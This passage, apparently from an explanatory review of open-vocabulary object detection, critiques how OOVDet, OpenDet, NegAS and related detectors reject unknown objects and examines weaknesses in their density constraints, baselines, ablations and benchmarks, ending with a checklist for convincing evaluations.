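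Neither the table nor the other ablations include a result for training without the constraint. The feature plots are the only direct comparison, and they don't show how many more unknown objects the detector finds with the constraint.

### A possible cause in the formula

The density formula contains a normalising constant, $(2\pi h^2)^{-d/2}$, which makes the total probability under each curve equal to one. The constant is the same for a horse, a zebra and a branch, so it can't help to tell them apart. But it changes enormously with the bandwidth when there are many dimensions. In the standard version of OOVDet, the features have to match text vectors with 1,024 dimensions, and the constant's contribution to the log density is

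$$-512\,\log(2\pi h^2)$$

This is about +292 at a bandwidth of 0.3 and −712 at 0.8.

If every feature vector has length 1, as in a cosine comparison, two vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the rest of the formula can lower the log density by at most $2/h^2$. Every possible log density then lies between about 270 and 292 at a bandwidth of 0.3, and between −716 and −712 at 0.8. In the earlier example, the log densities of the zebra and the branch differ by only 1 at a bandwidth of 0.8.

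The ranges for the ten tested bandwidths don't overlap, so a fixed threshold can fall inside at most one of them. At every other bandwidth, the penalty applies to all samples or to none, wherever they lie. This is an inference from the printed formula, and Su and colleagues don't discuss it.

With a threshold of 0, for example, the penalty would apply to every sample at bandwidths up to 0.3 and to none from 0.4 upwards. The constraint would then do nothing at the standard setting of 0.8, and OOVDet's results would come from its OOV prompt, its samples and the rest of its loss. But this threshold doesn't fit the table well, because all the runs from 0.4 to 1.0 would have trained the same way. Their recall should then differ only by chance, yet it climbs from 5% to 73%.

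A threshold of −500 would fit better, although it would be an odd number to choose. The penalty would then apply to every sample up to a bandwidth of 0.6 and to none from 0.7, which is where recall passes 50%. The gradual rise before that point also has a possible explanation. When the penalty is on, its slope is

$$\nabla_f\log\hat p(f)=\frac{\bar f-f}{h^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is an average of the stored features that gives more weight to those near the sample. For the same gap between $f$ and $\bar f$, the push is about seven times as strong at a bandwidth of 0.3 as at 0.8. A strong push could reduce recall because OOVDet draws its OOV prompt from the neighbourhood of a class centre. Samples driven far from the known features may end up far from that prompt as well, and the detector would then not learn to match them to it. As the push weakens, recall recovers.

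This still leaves the result at 0.1 unexplained, since the push should be strongest there. Repeated runs would show whether that result is stable.

Numerical precision could cause a similar problem. At a bandwidth of 0.8, the density is around $10^{-309}$, far below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Code that calculates the density before taking its logarithm would round it to zero and lose all differences between samples. Working with logarithms throughout avoids this.

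The inference fails if the feature vectors are much longer than 1. At length 10, log densities at a bandwidth of 0.8 could spread over about 300 units, and a fixed threshold could separate some samples from others. The inference also fails if the code omits the constant or adjusts the threshold to the bandwidth. The README in OOVDet's code repository (binyisu's *Zero-Shot Out-of-Vocabulary Object Detection*) doesn't give the bandwidth, threshold or feature scaling. It also describes training on one graphics card with one image per batch, whereas the paper reports four cards and a batch size of four, so running the code as the README describes may not reproduce the published figures.

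Su and colleagues could settle this by reporting what share of samples exceeds the threshold at each bandwidth, and by training once without the constraint. A simple fix would be to set the threshold relative to the known objects, for example at the log density that 95% of the stored features exceed. The constant would then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

### How much compact clusters help in OpenDet

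OpenDet tightens the known clusters to leave more empty space around them, and separately trains an "unknown" output. It doesn't estimate densities. Han and colleagues tested each part alone, so their results show the effect of changing the clusters more clearly than OOVDet's do.

For the first part, a small network turns each region's features into a 128-dimensional vector $z$. A memory bank holds up to 256 such vectors for each known class, chosen to be varied. A contrastive loss pulls the vector of a car region towards the stored car vectors and pushes it away from those of other classes. The detector uses the small network only in training.

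The second part is the loss that ranks "unknown" above the other wrong classes. It leaves the true class out of the softmax and uses the probability of "unknown" among the remaining entries:

$$p'_u=\frac{e^{s_u}}{\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_u$ is the score for "unknown", $s_j$ the score for entry $j$ and $y$ the true class. The loss is $-w\log p'_u$, where $w$ is the weighting factor that OOVDet also uses.

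Han and colleagues tested each part on the same VOC and COCO images they used to compare selection rules. The last column comes from their supplement and measures how widely a class's features scatter.

| Version | AOSE | Unknown average precision | mAP, known classes | Scatter within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16,433 | 0% | 58.33% | 3.79 |
| Contrastive loss only | 15,162 | 0% | 58.54% | 2.83 |
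| "Unknown" output only | 12,018 | 14.27% | 57.91% | 3.05 |
| Both | 11,286 | 14.93% | 58.75% | 2.47 |

The contrastive loss reduced scatter by 25% but cut the number of mislabelled unknowns by only 8%. The "unknown" output reduced scatter less but cut the number of mislabelled unknowns by 27%. Tighter clusters therefore help, but training the detector to use an "unknown" label helps much more, and it also tightens the clusters without a loss designed to do so.

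A better image encoder did more than the contrastive loss. Han and colleagues replaced the encoder of an ordinary Faster R-CNN with a Swin Transformer. Mislabelled unknowns fell 13%, from 15,118 to 13,204, and mAP on the known classes rose by almost five points. OpenDet improved further with the same encoder, to 9,875 mislabelled unknowns.

Making the clusters as tight as possible is a mistake. The supplement reports what happens as the contrastive loss gets more weight:

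| Weight of the contrastive loss | WI | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.13 | 58.90% |
| 0.1 (standard) | 14.95 | 58.75% |
| 0.5 | 12.26 | 57.47% |
| 1.0 | 9.71 | 53.36% |

At the highest weight, unknown objects reduce precision less, but the detector loses more than five points of mAP. A cluster that is too tight may exclude an unusual horse that should still be labeled a horse.

*Open-World Objectness Modeling Unifies Novel Object Detection*, by Zhang, Ni and colleagues, reports a related problem with modelling the distribution of object features from few labelled classes. The estimated spread of the known features shrank rapidly towards zero and training failed to converge, so they changed the loss to preserve some variety in the features.

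One of their method's losses moves unknown objects towards high-density regions in the space of the "unknown" classifier. This also seems to contradict the low-density assumption, but an unknown object can match the "unknown" entry well and still lie far from the known clusters. On the first stage of an open-world benchmark, this loss reduced the number of mislabelled unknowns by more than 200 and raised unknown recall by 1.2 points. The method depends on good estimates of which image regions contain objects. When the researchers replaced those estimates with random values, the detector mislabelled more than 8,000 unknown objects and recall fell by about half.

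### Class anchors and a pseudo unknown embedding

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, treat near and far unknowns as separate problems. They build on YOLO-World, which tends to mislabel near unknowns and ignore far ones. They keep its weights frozen, tune only the embeddings of the known class names, and add a component for each kind of unknown.

For far unknowns, they add a pseudo unknown embedding to the list. It starts from the embedding of "object", $w_0$, and subtracts part of the average direction of the known classes:

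$$w_U=w_0-\alpha\frac{\bar w}{\|\bar w\|}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the known class embeddings and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Suppose a car has a similarity of 0.25 with "object" and 0.30 with the average known class, while a branch has 0.22 and 0.10. The word "object" alone matches the car better. After the subtraction, the car scores $0.25-0.4\times0.30=0.13$ and the branch 0.18, so the new entry favours the branch. It needs no training samples, and the user can recompute it whenever the list changes.

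For near unknowns, each known class has its own small network and a set of anchors, which are reference vectors for that class at different image scales. Training pulls the features of real cars towards the car anchors and pushes those of other classes and background away. A region's unknown score is the negative of its best match with any anchor:

$$S(z)=-\max_i \mu_i\cdot z$$

where $\mu_i$ is the anchor of class $i$ and $z$ is the region's vector in that class's space. A zebra that matches the word "horse" can still be far from the horse anchors. The detector reports a known object only if the region matches a listed name and its unknown score is low. It reports an unknown object if the region matches the pseudo unknown embedding or has a high unknown score.

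On a benchmark of everyday objects with 20 known classes, YOLO-World with the added word "object" found 16.6% of the unknown objects and mislabelled 9,070 of them. The full method found 73.5% and mislabelled 1,038, while mAP on the known classes hardly changed (71.9% before, 72.1% after). YOLO-UniOW, which uses no anchors or density term, had higher recall in a similar test but mislabelled about 55% more unknown objects.

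Li and colleagues also built a benchmark from nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes. In its first stage, the known classes are ten kinds of vehicle, while pedestrians and obstacles are unknown. Their results make it possible to separate the two components:

| Version | Unknown recall | AOSE | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World with "object" | 2.1% | 12,316 | 21.8% |
| With tuned class embeddings | 4.9% | 20,039 | 30.0% |
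| Tuned, with the pseudo unknown embedding | 24.5% | 18,241 | 30.0% |
| Tuned, with anchors | 28.8% | 1,653 | 28.2% |
| Tuned, with both | 45.5% | 1,724 | 28.1% |

Tuning on the known classes alone increased the number of mislabelled unknowns by 63%. Li and colleagues suggest that the embeddings adapted to street scenes, so the detector made more detections, both right and wrong. The anchors removed 92% of these errors but lowered mAP by about two points. The pseudo unknown embedding removed only 9% but raised recall by 20 points, almost as much as the anchors did. Using both raised recall by nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly recover different objects.

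This is the best evidence for tight clusters surrounded by empty space. It is stronger than the evidence for OOVDet's constraint because the comparison adds the anchors and changes little else. But the anchors also learn from background, which in street images very probably includes unlabelled pedestrians, so this result may have the same leakage problem as the OOV-VOC results.

Li and colleagues also report no precision for unknown objects, so the recall figures don't show how many "unknown" boxes were wrong. Recall depends on the choice of words and constants. On the everyday benchmark, YOLO-World found 16.6% of unknown objects with the word "object" but only 1.6% with "unknown" and 0.9% with "entity". Li and colleagues describe the choice of $\alpha$ as unimportant, yet recall on street scenes fell from 45.5% to about 38% when they changed it from 0.4 to either 0.2 or 0.8.

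The anchors don't solve the problem of unseen classes. Each anchor needs labelled boxes, so a traffic light that the user has only named has no anchor. If the detector applied the unknown score to it, the traffic light would probably look unlike every anchor and be rejected, even though it is on the list. Li and colleagues tested the detector on 1,203 named classes without further training, and its AP of 35.7 was the same as plain YOLO-World's. This shows that the frozen detector can still find named objects, but not that it can do so while the anchors are rejecting unknown ones.

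## How should a claimed improvement be judged?

Su and colleagues compared OOVDet with 12 other methods on two benchmarks, and OOVDet came first on every measure. Its leads range from tiny to large, and their size also depends on how the researchers built the rival methods.

### OOVDet's main results

The smaller benchmark, OOV-VOC, splits the 20 PASCAL VOC classes into 10 seen, 5 unseen and 5 OOV classes. The larger one, OOV-COCO, uses the 20 VOC classes as seen classes and adds 20 unseen and 40 OOV classes from COCO. The table compares OOVDet with the best rival on each measure, with the rival's name in brackets.

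| Measure | OOV-VOC, best rival | OOV-VOC, OOVDet | OOV-COCO, best rival | OOV-COCO, OOVDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOV recall | 47.71% (MSP) | 56.42% | 22.83% (CoOp) | 27.60% |
| OOV average precision | 7.95% (CoOp) | 10.65% | 5.24% (OpenDet) | 10.09% |
| AOSE | 2,228 (CED-FOOD) | 2,142 | 4,278 (Max Energy) | 4,222 |
| WI | 4.30 (Max Energy) | 3.95 | 3.18 (FOODv2) | 3.12 |
| mAP, unseen classes | 15.45% (EDL) | 21.40% | 15.31% (CoOp) | 15.89% |
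| mAP, seen classes | 79.13% (EDL) | 79.30% | 50.62% (FOODv1) | 51.15% |

MSP and Max Energy measure uncertainty from the class scores, and EDL estimates how much evidence supports each class. FOODv1 and FOODv2 are earlier methods by Su.

OOV recall rises by 8.7 points on OOV-VOC and 4.8 on OOV-COCO, each about a fifth of the best competing method's recall. OOV average precision nearly doubles on OOV-COCO. But AOSE, the count of unknown objects given known labels, falls by only 86 (4%) on OOV-VOC and 56 (1%) on OOV-COCO.

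This is a strict comparison, because no single rival is best on every measure. On OOV-VOC, MSP has the highest recall of the rivals but an AOSE of 2,651, while CED-FOOD has the lowest AOSE but finds only 44.2% of the unknown objects. If the published figures are reliable, OOVDet has higher recall and a lower AOSE than either of them.

### Finding more unknowns and mislabelling fewer

Recall and AOSE can improve separately because a detector can also ignore an object. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 unlisted objects, and a detector marks 450 as unknown, gives 300 a listed name and ignores 250. If a new method marks 100 of the ignored objects as unknown, recall rises from 45% to 55% and AOSE stays at 300. If it instead ignores 100 of the mislabelled objects, AOSE falls to 200 and recall stays at 45%.

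Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, show how a detector can make fewer mistakes without finding more unknown objects. They fine-tune detectors to treat objects that resemble the known classes as background. This cut false detections on unknown objects by 91% for a YOLO detector trained on driving scenes, but the detector doesn't report those objects as unknown.

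OOVDet's lead over the best rivals looks more like a gain in finding ignored objects than in correcting mislabelled ones, since recall rises and AOSE hardly changes. But AOSE may count boxes rather than objects in these results, so another explanation is possible. In one test run, with a mask ratio of 0.25, OOVDet had a recall of 70.66% and an AOSE of 2,487. If AOSE counted each object only once, the 2,487 mislabelled objects would have to fit within the 29.34% that were not recalled, so the test set would need at least 8,476 OOV objects. That is implausible for 5 of the 20 classes, because it is more than half of all the labelled objects in VOC's 2007 test set, which is probably the one used here.

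If AOSE counts boxes, a dog with one "OOV" box and one "horse" box raises both recall and AOSE. OOVDet may then be adding correct boxes without removing the wrong ones on the same objects. A planner that receives both labels still needs a way to choose between them. Su and colleagues could show whether this happens by reporting the share of OOV objects that get only an "OOV" label, only a listed name, both, or neither.

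### How strong are the baselines?

OOVDet builds on RegionCLIP and lowers its AOSE by 17% on OOV-VOC (from 2,567 to 2,142) and by 49% on OOV-COCO (from 8,252 to 4,222). The OOV-COCO result is the most impressive reduction in errors in the results, but it reflects RegionCLIP's high starting error count more than OOVDet's performance.

The EDL version, also built on RegionCLIP, has an AOSE of 4,301 on OOV-COCO, 48% below the baseline. According to the appendix, both versions use EDL's uncertainty estimate to choose stand-ins for unknown objects. They seem to differ mainly in the loss that sets the boundary, as one uses OpenDet's and the other CED-FOOD's. Changing that loss apparently produces almost all of the reduction without any part of OOVDet. On OOV-VOC, the same change raises AOSE slightly, from 2,567 to 2,702.

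Most of the other baselines are also reconstructions. Su and colleagues had to adapt them because few methods existed for this task, and they built them all on RegionCLIP to remove differences between detectors. But this means the row labelled "OpenDet" shows how OpenDet's way of choosing samples works inside RegionCLIP. The original OpenDet might do better or worse.

CED-FOOD shows how much the set-up can matter. Its recall of unlisted classes, on the same division of VOC classes, was 79.6% in the original test but is 44.2% here. The original task was easier because training included a few labelled examples of the five classes that are unseen here. Those five classes are listed, though, so it's surprising that losing their examples would nearly halve the recall of unlisted ones. A difference in training could be part of the reason.

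The rival methods' rankings also change a lot between the benchmarks. MSP has the highest recall of the 12 rivals on OOV-VOC but the ninth highest on OOV-COCO. CED-FOOD has the lowest AOSE on OOV-VOC but the second highest on OOV-COCO. OOVDet ranks first on both benchmarks, which is a point in its favour, but the large shifts among the rivals suggest that any one rival's result depends heavily on settings or chance.

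The results table also has errors that make it harder to trust:

- OpenDet's mAP on unseen classes is 2.43%, exactly the same as its OOV average precision. The overall mAP implies about 11%, so someone probably copied the wrong number.
- APLGOS, another rival, has an overall mAP of 42.62%, but its results on seen and unseen classes imply about 52.3%.
- The reference for MSP leads to a paper on a different method, ReAct. MSP uses the highest softmax probability, while ReAct limits large feature values before it computes a score. It's therefore unclear which method achieved the best rival recall on OOV-VOC.
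- If OOVDet's true unseen mAP is about 17.5%, as its other results suggest, its lead over EDL on unseen classes is about 2 points instead of 6.

None of these errors changes OOVDet's recall or AOSE. The comparison also leaves out some simple alternatives, such as adding the word "object" or a random vector to RegionCLIP's list.

### Is the lead larger than the noise?

The preprint reports no repeated runs. The results of a single run depend partly on chance, because training uses the images in random order. OOVDet also draws its OOV prompt at random, so another draw might give a recall noticeably different from the reported 56.42%.

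Tests of different settings show that Su and colleagues' lead in AOSE on OOV-VOC depends on one particular combination. With the smaller image encoder, the standard version of their method has an AOSE of 2,142. Five variations in the wording of the prompts or the mask ratio have between 2,406 and 2,642, all worse than three of the rivals.

The lead in recall is more robust. Four of the five variations find more unknown objects than the best rival, and the fifth finds 44.8%, three points below that rival. Larger changes can still remove the lead, as the bandwidth results showed.

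The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they use for the main results, and they don't mention a separate validation set with other unknown classes. The best of many settings tried on the test data is likely to be a lucky run. This probably didn't inflate OOVDet's recall, because seven of the settings they tried had higher recall than the one they chose. It may have inflated overall mAP and AOSE, because the chosen setting had the best results on both among those reported for the smaller encoder. They could instead hide a few of the seen classes during development, use those as the unknowns when choosing settings, and run the final version once on the real OOV classes.

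Changing the image encoder improves recall more than changing the method does. OOVDet gains 18 points of recall from the larger encoder, twice its lead over the best rival. Even with a single plain prompt template per class, the larger version finds 71.1% of the unknown objects. There are no results for RegionCLIP or the other rivals with this encoder, so we don't know whether OOVDet's lead would grow, shrink or disappear.

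This also makes the results harder to reproduce. The instructions in binyisu's code repository put the trained weights in a folder named after the larger encoder, so a user who downloads them probably gets a different model from the one in the main table. The same page mentions "novel class fine-tuning", which is part of few-shot detection, not zero-shot detection. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier project, but it makes the exact procedure uncertain.

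### Which part of OOVDet is responsible?

OOVDet introduces a synthesised prompt, a gradient-based way of choosing samples and a density constraint. None of the published tests removes any of them, so we don't know which ones help.

A first answer would take 12 training runs, three each of the full method and of versions with a random vector as the OOV prompt, random proposals as samples, or no density constraint. That is about as many runs as the published test of ten bandwidths and a few other settings. Su and colleagues also say that modelling OOV objects doesn't compromise detection of the listed classes. To support this, they would have to train a version with no OOV entry.

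ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026. The abstract on the conference website makes the same claims as the preprint and adds no figures, so it doesn't answer any of these questions.

### Would it work with a new list?

OOVDet is "zero-shot" in the sense that it trains without boxes for the unseen classes. Training does use their names, so the names the user will ask for are known in advance. OOVDet synthesises the OOV prompt from all the listed names, including the unseen ones, and then trains the image features against both that prompt and those names.

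This limit matters because the main attraction of a vision-language detector is that a user can change the list at any time. If someone adds "wheelchair" after training, OOVDet might still reject wheelchairs, because the training images may have contained some that it learned to match with the OOV prompt. Making a new OOV prompt is quick, but the image features have already adapted to the old one, and adapting them to the new one may take another 120,000 training steps.

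The benchmarks don't test whether a detector has learned a general way to reject unlisted objects or has only learned to recognise particular objects as OOV, because each benchmark has one fixed class list. A simple test would be to swap some unseen and OOV classes after training. A detector that had learned a general way should do about as well with the new list, while one that had learned particular objects would do much worse. Swapping classes would also show whether the results on OOV-VOC depend on which five classes are the unknowns.

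Su and colleagues also tested OOVDet on four other datasets, which cover road obstacles, unusual objects in everyday scenes and defects in manufactured goods. But they show only example pictures, where OOVDet marks the strange objects and the baseline often mislabels them. These examples show that OOVDet can work outside the benchmarks, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Applying the same tests to NegAS

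Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for NegAS. They tested each of its two main parts separately, applied it to two detectors and repeated some of the runs. In their main result, with the VOC classes as the known ones, NegAS lowers YOLO-World's FPR95 by 11.4 points for unknown objects from COCO and by 25.5 points for unknown objects from OpenImages.

The headline result compares NegAS, which includes prompt tuning on the known classes, with YOLO-World as released. With COCO, tuning alone accounts for almost two thirds of the gain. With OpenImages, it accounts for less than 2 of the 25.5 points. NegAS also lowers Grounding DINO's FPR95 in all four tests, but Zhang and colleagues give no result for tuning alone there.

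They also compared scoring rules fairly, by changing only the score used with the same detector. For YOLO-World without tuning, the NegAS score had an FPR95 of 13.5% with COCO and 38.8% with OpenImages. NegLabel, an earlier rule that also uses negative names, had an FPR95 of 18.2% with COCO and 45.8% with OpenImages.

The large gain on OpenImages depends on the exact settings. The table shows how FPR95 changes when one setting is changed at a time, with VOC as the known classes. "Noise" is random variation that NegAS adds to the negative names' vectors during training.

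| Version | Unknowns from COCO | Unknowns from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning only | 13.9% | 47.0% |
| Standard NegAS (20 names, noise 0.05) | 9.9% | 23.3% |
| 1 name | 12.9% | 42.3% |
| 5 names | 12.4% | 38.7% |
| 10 names | 13.6% | 40.6% |
| 30 names | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| No noise | 9.9% | 33.4% |
| Noise 0.01 | 11.9% | 36.0% |
| Noise 0.1 | 15.7% | 41.9% |
| Extra loss covers known objects too | 10.9% | 32.2% |

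With OpenImages, every version beats prompt tuning alone, which is good evidence that the approach helps. But the standard version improves FPR95 by 24 points, while the eight variations improve it by 5 to 15. If the best number of names were about 20, we would expect 10 and 30 names to give results between the best and the worst, but both are close to the result for a single name.

The noise results are odd too, because noise of 0.05 is better than none but 0.01 is worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise helps each name cover a wider range of unknown objects, and that this matters more for OpenImages because its classes are less similar to the names. This could explain the gain at 0.05, but not the loss at 0.01.

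NegAS selects the names least similar to the known classes. If all the lists came from the same candidates, the list of 30 would contain the list of 20 plus ten names closer to the known classes, which might match real known objects and lower their scores. Removing those ten names one at a time could test this. The standard result might also be due to chance.

Repeated runs would help show whether an improvement is real, but most of those available cover other results. Zhang and colleagues used three random seeds to measure accuracy on the known classes, where they say NegAS brings no real improvement on VOC. They also repeated the FPR95 tests three times for different prompts and language-model settings, but only with COCO. Those results varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points. There are no repeats for OpenImages, where the claimed gain is largest.

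Some older detectors do better than NegAS on OpenImages. SyncOOD, which uses an image generator to paint new objects into training pictures, has an FPR95 of 13.3%, and WFS has 11.3%. On COCO, both are above 36%, far behind NegAS. When the driving dataset BDD100K supplies the known classes and COCO the unknown objects, WFS has 21.8%. NegAS has 20.9% in the main table but 21.9% in the ablation table, so it is unclear which method does better.

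### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

NegAS, like many other studies that report FPR95 for detectors, follows the test procedure of *VOS*. The test pictures of unknown objects should contain no known objects, so every detection in them counts as a mistake.

For *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya and colleagues checked the pictures by hand and found that many do contain known objects. People or parts of people appear in 106 pictures, and dining tables in 142. In many of the table pictures, annotators had labelled the food, spoons and glasses but not the table, so a correct detection of the table counts as an error.

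Wu and colleagues estimate that about 13% of the objects detected in these pictures belong to known classes. The effect on FPR95 is easy to work out. Let $c$ be the share of detections that are really correct, and suppose that these pass the threshold as often as other correct detections, 95% of the time. If $f$ is the true false positive rate, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured FPR95}=0.95\,c+(1-c)\,f$$

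If $c$ is 0.13, even a perfect method would have a measured FPR95 of 12.4%, and a method measured at 20% would have a true rate of only 8.8%. NegAS has a measured FPR95 of 9.9% with COCO, which is below 12.4%. Its pictures therefore probably contain fewer known objects than a $c$ of 0.13 implies, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues removed the overlapping categories.

The pictures that set the threshold have the opposite problem, because some contain unknown objects such as camels and penguins. The threshold has to accept 95% of the detections in these pictures. If the detector calls a camel a horse and the rejection rule correctly marks it as unknown, this counts as an error and may force a looser threshold. A looser threshold lets more unknown objects through in the other pictures.

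Both problems tend to make methods look worse than they are. They can also distort comparisons between methods, because a method that wrongly rejects real people gets a better score.

### Pictures that don't affect the score

Pictures with no detections don't affect AUROC or FPR95. A Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes detected nothing in up to 59% of pictures, and one trained on VOC detected nothing in 27% of pictures from OpenImages and 36% of those from COCO.

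Montoya and colleagues removed the pictures that contained known objects, added new pictures, and sorted the resulting set by how similar the unknown objects are to the known classes. For a detector trained on VOC, a fox or a zebra is "near", and objects without a close relative among the known classes are "far". For a detector trained on driving scenes, nearly all the objects in COCO and OpenImages are unfamiliar, so they are labelled "farther". The new benchmark has 7,767 pictures.

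The table shows four of their results with unknown objects from COCO. GEN rejects detections based on how evenly the detector spreads its probability over the classes, and the Mahalanobis rule uses the distance to the nearest class centre. The last three columns add up to 100%.

| Detector and rule | Unknown objects | AUROC | Found | Mislabelled | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with GEN | Near | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
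| Faster R-CNN with GEN | Far | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Faster R-CNN with GEN | Farther | 78.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| RT-DETR with Mahalanobis | Farther | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, has an almost perfect AUROC and an FPR95 of only 5.0% in the last row, but it misses three quarters of the unknown objects. Faster R-CNN mislabels fewer objects as they become less familiar, but only because it misses more of them. The share of boxed objects it mislabels rises from about one in three for near objects to two in five for farther ones.

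These differences matter for OOVDet because Su and colleagues report a single recall figure for all the OOV classes. Without results for each class, readers can't tell whether a recall of 27.6% on OOV-COCO means that the detector finds about a quarter of the objects in every class, or most of the objects in a few classes and almost none in the others.

A rule that works well in one detector can fail in another. GEN finds 26.1% of near objects from COCO with Faster R-CNN and none with RT-DETR, while the Mahalanobis rule finds 0.2% with Faster R-CNN and 22.8% with RT-DETR. OOVDet has been tested only on RegionCLIP, so its results may not carry over to detectors such as YOLO-World or Grounding DINO.

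Counts of found and ignored objects depend on complete labels, while AUROC and FPR95 don't, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure. Across all their tests, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with most of the newer measures but not at all with unknown precision.

### What to look for in an evaluation

A convincing evaluation of a new method would report:

- how many unknown objects the detector finds, mislabels and ignores, because RT-DETR ignored three quarters of them with an AUROC of 99.1%
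- repeated runs for the result that the paper claims as its main improvement, because NegAS has none for OpenImages
- results with each new part removed or replaced by something simpler, because OOVDet's results don't show which of its three parts helps
- settings chosen on other unknown classes than those in the final test, because OOVDet's lead in AOSE on OOV-VOC disappears in all five variations
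- baselines with the same encoder, training and tuning, because a different loss alone nearly halved RegionCLIP's errors on OOV-COCO
- test pictures that someone has checked for known objects, because even a perfect method could otherwise have an FPR95 of about 12%
- separate results for familiar-looking and unfamiliar objects, because Faster R-CNN found 26% of the near ones and 3% of the farther ones
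- a test with a list of names that the detector didn't have during training, because OOVDet's benchmarks never change the list.
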